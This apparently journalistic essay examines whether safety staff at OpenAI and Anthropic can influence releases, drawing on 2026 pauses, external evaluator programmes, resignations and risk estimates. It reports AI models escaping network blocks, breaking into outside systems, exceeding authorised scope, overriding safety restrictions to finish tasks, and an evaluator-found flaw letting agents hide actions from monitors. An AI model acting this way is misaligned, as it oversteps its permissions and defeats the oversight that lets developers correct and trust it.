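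Fortune reported that month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to the promised 20%. Fortune's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team, were anonymous, but Leike's public account fits theirs. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

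That explanation is reasonable in principle, since alignment researchers who work beside the people training a model may have more influence than a separate group. But a separate group with a promised budget can complain if it doesn't receive it. Once its members belong to other teams, their managers can move them to more urgent work without anyone outside noticing. The episode is strong evidence that safety leaders at OpenAI could not enforce a public promise of resources. It is weaker evidence about whether they could block a release, because Leike did not describe a case in which he advised against releasing a model and was overruled.

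Teams outside safety also competed for computing power. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* relays accounts from early 2026 of researchers competing for computing credits and executives' approval as OpenAI concentrated on ChatGPT. Teams working on images and video felt neglected too. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power.

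### Two smaller teams and a reorganisation

OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, as the team's head, Miles Brundage, was leaving. The team had advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most work. Its other members moved to other teams. OpenAI said it supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry, but this does not explain why it did not appoint a successor.

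OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. It had six or seven people, whose job was to help staff and the public understand the company's mission of making sure that very advanced AI benefits everyone. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved them to other work and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". The company described the change as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business.

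Neither team decided whether a model was safe to release, so closing them removed no formal check. But the closures show how easily OpenAI could close a group whose work no product depended on. OpenAI reportedly also broke up its Preparedness team in July 2026, though this is disputed. If true, that would matter more, because the team ran the tests that release decisions depend on.

Reorganisation can also give staff a clearer role. When the head of Preparedness stepped down in 2025, OpenAI told Obsolete that it had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, while several teams shared the practical work. The chief executive can consult a single group more easily, and its advice is less likely to get lost among competing teams. But the reorganisation apparently left the Preparedness programme without a full-time head for the rest of the year.

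### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect them. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, published on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back in that situation if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Anthropic also found its own rules hard to apply. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company admitted its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should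 do. It also commits the company to publishing safety goals and grading its own progress towards them.

The serious argument about rivals fits what Amodei has said for years about staying among the leaders. A modest promise that executives would keep is also better than a stricter one they would break under pressure. But the change weakened the safety staff's position. An evaluator who found a dangerous model without adequate protections could previously point to a rule that required a pause. Now she also has to persuade executives that Anthropic is far enough ahead of its rivals to pause. Executives know more about Anthropic's lead than she does, and they have a financial interest in the decision.

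OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The clause itself is narrower, because OpenAI may relax its protections only if it confirms that another developer has released such a model without comparable protections, and if relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Safety staff could object that any of these conditions was unmet, but the chief executive would still decide whether the company had met them.

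### What the companies stopped in 2026

Against this record, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or held back valuable work several times in 2026.

| What they stopped or restricted | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | two weeks | the Hugging Face attack and test results on Astra |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | until 28 August | the same |
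| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | a model in training got past a network block on 20 September |
| OpenAI: general access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities | from its release on 3 September | tests that put it at the "critical" level |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | missed its planned October date; a successor came out on 17 November | alignment tests |
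| Anthropic: higher-risk training and some hacking tests | several weeks | break-ins by its own models |
| Anthropic: the first stage of training a new model | more than a month | concern that someone could steal its technology |

#### The summer pauses

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by no longer running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give an amount. It did say that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

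An accident made these pauses urgent, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. The other cause was a finding by staff on 7 August that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking. In that respect the framework worked, because a test result changed what the company did, weeks before Astra was ready to sell.

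The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a critical model until it had specified adequate protections, which it had not written in advance. Not For Private Gain argues that the company improvised them when it needed them. Some Astra training continued in August under new security rules while other work stayed paused. The people who wanted to continue development were therefore partly responsible for deciding which protections would allow it.

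A different weakness appeared in the weeks before the attack. According to the campaign's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious behaviour by the agents to the hacking evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. As far as the public record shows, the people who looked into the problem did not ask for a stop, so no executive overruled them. If they had misjudged the danger, more authority would not have helped them.

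OpenAI reacted much faster in September. After a model in training exploited a faulty setting and gained limited internet access, the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. As before, an accident prompted the halt, but this one had caused far less damage, so the threshold for stopping seems to have fallen.

#### Astra and its successor

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the critical level for hacking, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of approved testers can use the full abilities. The company gave up some sales by restricting those abilities, but it still released its flagship model. This is consistent with safety staff being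 able to shape a release but seldom prevent it.

GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because OpenAI gave up expected sales over its own staff's test results. Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, a customer who asked it to fix one file could not be sure that it would leave the others alone.

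However, the report did not establish who recommended the decision or whether anyone argued against it. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so an executive who cared only about lawsuits and customers might have made the same choice. The case shows that test results can stop a major release at OpenAI, but not that safety concerns alone can. Showing that would require a case in which the company stopped a model that was dangerous to the public but fully satisfactory to its buyers.

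#### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also acted after an accident, suspending higher-risk training and some hacking tests when it discovered that its models had entered other organisations' systems. It put off the first stage of training its new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft. This delay is more interesting because The Indian Express, summarising the share prospectus, treats it as separate from those incidents.

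A month's delay is long when rivals release new models every few weeks, and Anthropic told investors that such delays could hurt its competitive position. But the delay probably cost much less than Anthropic's monthly computing bill of about $1.5 billion, because most of the equipment could serve customers or run other experiments. Theft would have hurt Anthropic's business as well as public safety, so the decision fits both the fear and the business explanations.

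#### Two formal requests

Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that OpenAI's committee of directors had "sort of formally requested a delay" on two occasions. The company had also held up other models while it collected more data in response to the committee's questions. He said there was no pushback.

This is direct evidence of real authority, though Kolter was describing his own committee, and nobody has published which models he meant or how long they were delayed. Two cases are also too few to establish a habit. If OpenAI's leaders would accept only 22% of such requests, each independently of the last, they would still accept two in a row about one time in 20 (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Two acceptances out of two make a very low acceptance rate unlikely, but they are weak evidence about whether the rate is 50% or 100%.

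### What outside evaluators can see, and what they can block

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The arrangement is attractive to safety staff because an outsider's salary and promotion don't depend on the executives whose decision she is criticising.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine how the company monitored its agents, according to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but somebody accompanied them on site and their OpenAI laptops stayed in the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions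 from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the removals.

The longer programme began on 16 November with four organisations, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models secretly work against their developers and whether monitors would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of the company's alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly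 to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She points out that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

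The rules on publication also favour the company, though not completely. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms from Apollo. OpenAI may remove confidential material from a report, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. The limits on publishing what is said in conversations are tighter. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had dismissed a warning, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could prove it another way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could still report the refusal.

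UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main task of an embedded evaluator. An evaluator with that task could find out how often leaders reject their staff's advice.

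The published arrangements do not give these organisations a vote on a release or the right to stop a training run. Their power comes from finding faults the company then wants to fix, and from telling the public. METR could publish its estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, but it could not make the company slow down. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will admit embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

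Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made employees more careful about doing so. In early October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for METR, says in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details.

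OpenAI responded that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. Even if OpenAI is right, researchers who don't know exactly what they are allowed to share have a good reason to say less to an evaluator.

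### The record that would settle the dispute

Most of this evidence is about cases that became public because something went wrong or somebody left. A complete list of safety reviews over several years would be a better test. For each model and each large training run, it would include the staff's first recommendation, the version of that recommendation that reached the company's leaders, the decision and the reasons for it, the length of any delay, and what the company expected the delay to cost.

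The first recommendation matters because staff who expect to be overruled may stop asking for delays. Suppose two companies each carry out 40 reviews. At the first, staff recommend two delays and the leaders accept both. At the second, staff recommend ten and the leaders reject three. The second company has overruled 30% of its staff's requests and the first has overruled none, yet staff delayed seven models at the second and only two at the first. The first company's models may simply have been safer, or its staff may have learned to request only what their leaders would accept. Early drafts would help show which explanation is right.

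The expected cost of a delay matters because the three explanations of hiring imply different limits on how much money leaders would give up for one. Fear of catastrophe would be the best explanation if leaders repeatedly gave up large sums to avoid a danger that customers would not have noticed and courts would probably not have punished.

Some of these records should already exist, because OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose when and how the board's committee has delayed a model, and whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes before the July attack. It asked for this in the first annual report on OpenAI's mission, which the company had to publish about a year after its restructuring.

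A court may obtain the documents first. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who blamed the July attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has ruled on that claim. To prove it, the state will probably demand internal messages about who wanted to stop the tests, who wanted to continue them, and who decided.

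## What safety staff say about the risk, and why some resign

Until a court or a company publishes those messages, staff's public statements are the main evidence of what they think. They said a lot in the autumn of 2026, though the most widely read warning came from a man who did not work in safety.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. For three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he had worked to make models more capable through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, that the post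 had more than 115 million views a day later.

His claims about Anthropic were milder than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it but never called it fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners eventually. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*. When he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he seems to have been criticizing the race itself rather than accusing Anthropic of breaking a rule.

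Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview, he found the company's efforts sincere. He still concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

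He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, and his warning could only lower their value. These facts make it hard to dismiss his post as advertising, though they have no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), but two of its safety researchers did. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought the company was doing what it could, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*,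 he said he thought the risk from present models was low.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, says he stays because he hopes his research will make human extinction less likely, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All by the End of the Decade'* (2026). He wrote that developers carry on because they have commercial incentives and believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He also wrote that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones, though nobody has checked this with a survey.

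These replies are better evidence of why companies hire than Coxon's post is, because both men who replied hold safety jobs. They are the replies one would expect if safety staff fear a catastrophe and hope to prevent it.

### Estimates that measure different things

On 9 September, the day after Coxon's announcement, OpenAI said that Paul Christiano had joined its nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, but his new role is to oversee the company rather than work on its safety staff. On joining, he warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would lose control of AI very soon, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

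Christiano described how the danger could arise. If AI takes over AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Meanwhile, training by reward might teach agents to hide what they do and gather power, because both can help them score well. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj quotes him as saying he joined because OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". Christiano asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify, and it is sensible to judge his own appointment the same way.

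Tao Lin works on Anthropic's safeguards team, which blocks requests for help with weapons and hacking. On 15 November, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that opposes building superhuman AI for now, published an hour-long interview with him. Many reports led with his 20% estimate of the risk from AI, but they defined that risk differently. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) describes it as the chance of humanity losing meaningful control. In Infobae's fuller account, *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a quedar sin trabajo para siempre* (2026), Lin gives it as the chance that AI removes humanity from the equation completely. He thought outright extinction less likely, since an AI that took control might find it easier to make a deal with people than to kill them.

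| Person | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | ten years | above 10% |
| Lin | AI removes humanity from the equation | not stated | about 20% |
| Lin | AI takes control, perhaps leaving most people alive | not stated | below 50% |
| Christiano | AI takes control, if developers build it as fast as they can | not stated | about 50% |
| Christiano | catastrophic loss of control | one year | 4% |
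| Christiano | catastrophic loss of control | three years | 15% |

Christiano's 50% comes from lectures he gave in November, speaking for himself, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, introduce and reprint. He hopes for better odds, because he expects people to take some precautions. The 4% and 15% come second-hand from the business site Inc. Russia, which dates them to September, so they deserve less trust. If they are accurate, he expects the danger to grow. A steady 4% a year would add up to

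1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

over three years. To reach 15%, the risk in the second and third years has to average about 5.9%.

The numbers in the table are personal judgements about different events, over different periods and under different assumptions, so an average of them would not be meaningful. The people who gave them all think the danger is far too large to ignore, but none of them calls it certain.

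Lin's remarks about his own workplace are more useful than his percentages. He described immense pressure to release models and rush safety tests, and he wants companies to slow research to about a quarter of its current pace. He said that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 break safety restrictions when doing so helps them finish a user's task, even if the user wants the restrictions to come first. He also said the mood at Anthropic had changed in recent months, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack but also because of Coxon's departure. The company had since invested more in safety, he said, but he did not think it was enough.

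This is rare insider testimony about what changes a safety budget. The attack fits all three explanations of hiring, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The resignation is slightly easier to interpret. It revealed no new danger to Anthropic's executives, who had written about the same risks for years, so if it did increase the budget, it probably did so through publicity or staff morale.

### A letter from more than a thousand employees

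Resignations are individual cases, but more than 1,200 people signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them in its first days. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that AI may soon do AI research on its own, that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country can safely slow down alone.

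The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination* explains that the employees asked for the ability to slow AI development, not for a slowdown now. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, therefore overstates their request. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for slowing development should take.

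The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress* also lists staff of Microsoft, the French developer Mistral, and Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* says employees of xAI were conspicuously missing. It reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list for company names on 28 July and divided the number of matches for each company by the number of employees LinkedIn showed.

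| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Share with another staff count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 10.3% of 5,300 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4.4% of 8,000 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 5.0% of 4,000 |

The last column uses staff figures from other sources: the estimate for Anthropic from its prospectus, OpenAI's target for the end of 2026, and Olson's figure for Google DeepMind. OpenAI is unlikely to have passed its December target by July, so Trask's 3.3% is probably too low. Google's share is the least certain, because some of its signatories may work outside DeepMind. Anthropic has the highest share whichever staff figures are used.

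Most of the signatories cannot have worked in safety. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March. Even if that number had doubled by July and all of them had signed, more than half of Anthropic's signatures would have come from other employees. Worry about the pace of AI therefore extends beyond people whose jobs depend on that worry.

It is less clear whether the letter shows fear. Mowshowitz writes that many employees are "terrified", but he also praises its wording for letting people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request, so signing was not an act of dissent there, and some employees may have signed because their boss had. It is just as hard to tell what the 90% or more who didn't sign think, since they include people who disagreed, people who never sign anything and people who had not yet seen the letter.

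### Daniel Kokotajlo and the price of speaking

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He later told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

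Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, days after Leike resigned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the clause should not have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company papers he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back those shares. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

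That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to stop using such agreements, set up anonymous ways to report risks, and not retaliate against people who go public when nothing else works. Six of the 13 withheld their names. That summer, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. In its October 2024 safety framework, it promised not to use such clauses to discourage staff from raising safety concerns.

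The law has since changed. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and it does not cover posts on social media. Coxon, a pretraining researcher who went public on X, would probably have met neither condition for protection.

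The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationally.

Companies still have a right to protect confidential information, and it is hard to draw the line between a secret and a safety concern. That distinction was central to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. Employees whose savings depend on their company's reputation also have a financial reason to keep quiet, even if nobody threatens them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Reuters, cited by IBTimes UK, expected the listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper.

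### Why these voices are a poor sample

People who fear a catastrophe are more likely to apply for a job preventing one. Lin told Palisade that he had gone through periods of visceral fear in early 2023 and late 2024, and that he grew used to it. He had been at Anthropic for about 18 months by November 2026, so both periods came before he joined, and his worry cannot simply be a result of what he saw there. Employers also select whom they hire, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic hires for cultural fit.

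However, many AI researchers elsewhere believe in the danger. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5%, and well over a third of respondents said at least 10%. Although only about 15% of those invited replied and the survey is now old, it suggests that Hubinger's figure is high but not extremely unusual.

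Public attention also distorts the picture, because newspapers report resignations but not the hundreds of people at Anthropic who went to work as usual on 9 September. Very few of those who leave protest publicly. Reporter.gr mentions one who did, an Anthropic safety researcher who left earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in peril. People who resign because they find the fears exaggerated have much less reason to post about it publicly.

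Employees may keep quiet about the risk whatever they think of it. Some may think their leaders are reckless but want to protect their shares, while others may think extinction is nonsense but work with colleagues who take it seriously. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and admit them in private, but he was describing only the people he knew.

Insiders can also be wrong. Ram Bala, a professor at Santa Clara University who studies the AI industry, told IT Brew that the extinction-level risks are overblown. Olson's September column, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, quotes Amjad Masad, whose company Replit builds on Anthropic's models. He doubts that an "intelligence explosion" is as real as Anthropic's staff think, because he expects bottlenecks that take years to clear. Safety staff know more than Bala or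 Masad about what unreleased models do in tests, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how quickly factories, laboratories and governments respond.

### Should a worried person take the job?

One reason to join is access to the most capable models, which exist inside a few companies months before anyone else can study them. An alignment researcher there can retrain a model to see whether a fix works, while embedded outside evaluators get agreed questions and limited time. Companies also make release decisions internally, and someone has to be there to object. Another reason is that if every worried person stayed away, the jobs would go to people who worry less.

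Olson disagrees in her column. She finds Anthropic's reasoning circular and asks why an intelligence explosion would make everyone safer just because it began at a company with good intentions. Each respected researcher who joins makes the company look more trustworthy to regulators, customers and future recruits. Some safety research also speeds up AI development, as training on human judgements did. People who depend on an employer for salary, friends and shares may find it harder each year to notice when their original reason for joining no longer applies.

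The argument about who would otherwise fill the post is a weaker reason to stay or to quit than it looks. Suppose Anthropic could replace a safety researcher with someone 90% as good. By staying, she adds only a tenth of the post's value and is responsible for only a tenth of whatever it does to speed up the race. Similarly, another engineer could do Coxon's pretraining work, so his departure by itself slowed Anthropic very little. Lin made roughly this point. He did not think that quitting makes anyone safer, and said that Coxon's television interviews were what mattered. Nobody else could have given those interviews, and they might have drawn much less attention if he had still worked at Anthropic.

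Lin went further and argued that it can be right to work on making AI more powerful even if one expects it to kill everyone. Such work is much harder to defend than safety work, because the worker must be confident that her company's lead reduces the danger by more than her work increases it, and she has a financial interest in believing so. Coxon asked researchers still at the companies whether they should stay quiet or "call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning.

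80,000 Hours has given qualified advice on working at frontier companies for years. Its career review says that such a job may be the best option for some readers and harmful for others, and advises them to work out carefully which it would be. The review is more favorable to safety and security posts than to jobs that mainly make models more capable. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine kinds of work, including advocacy, grantmaking and government policy, which people can do without joining a developer.

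In July 2024, after the resignations at OpenAI, Raymond Arnold, who helps run the discussion forum LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours to remove all of OpenAI's jobs from its job board. He argued that the company had broken its promises to safety staff, and that newcomers who trusted the board would struggle to judge whether a post with "safety" in its title would let them do any good. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that listing a job does not mean endorsing the employer, and they kept OpenAI's safety and security jobs on the board. Arnold's criticism is strongest for junior applicants, who have little to bargain with. A well-known researcher can negotiate for computing power and resign publicly if the company doesn't provide it.

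The disagreement is largely about whether leaders act on what safety staff find. Someone who thinks leaders usually do should want more good people inside the companies, while someone who thinks they rarely do should expect those people to achieve more at an outside evaluator or in government, where their employer has no model to sell.

### What an anonymous survey would have to ask

Surveys of these staff are feasible. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, mentions that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027, so somebody has already asked them for forecasts. A survey that could help explain the hiring would need questions like these:

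- What is the chance that AI kills nearly everyone by the end of 2036? What is the chance that people permanently lose control of it but mostly survive?
- What would you have answered in the month before you took this job?
- Which kind of harm took up most of your working time last month?
- By how much does your own work change the risk, and by how much does your company as a whole?
- In the past year, did you want to delay or restrict a model? Did you say so, and what happened?
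- Have you kept a safety concern to yourself because of your shares, confidentiality terms or fear of dismissal?
- Would you stay if the shares you have not yet earned were worth nothing?

The question about the month before joining is meant to distinguish people who were already afraid when they joined from people who became afraid at work. Memory is unreliable, so it would be better to ask new recruits on their first day and again a year later.

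An independent body would have to run the survey, because few people will tell their employer that they distrust it. Small teams need extra protection, since "biologist, joined in March" may identify one person. A method called randomised response helps with yes-or-no questions. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads, and tells the truth on tails, so that no single "yes" proves anything. If 65% of the answers are "yes", the true share is about

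2 × 0.65 − 1 = 30%.

Because the coin adds noise, the margin of error with 300 answers would be roughly 11 percentage points either way, which is good enough to tell whether silence is rare or common.

A low response rate would be a bigger problem. If 60% of the staff replied and half of those put the risk of extinction above 10%, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. Engineers who build and sell the models should be asked the same questions, to show whether safety staff's views are unusual. So should people who left in the past three years, since most of them have never explained why.
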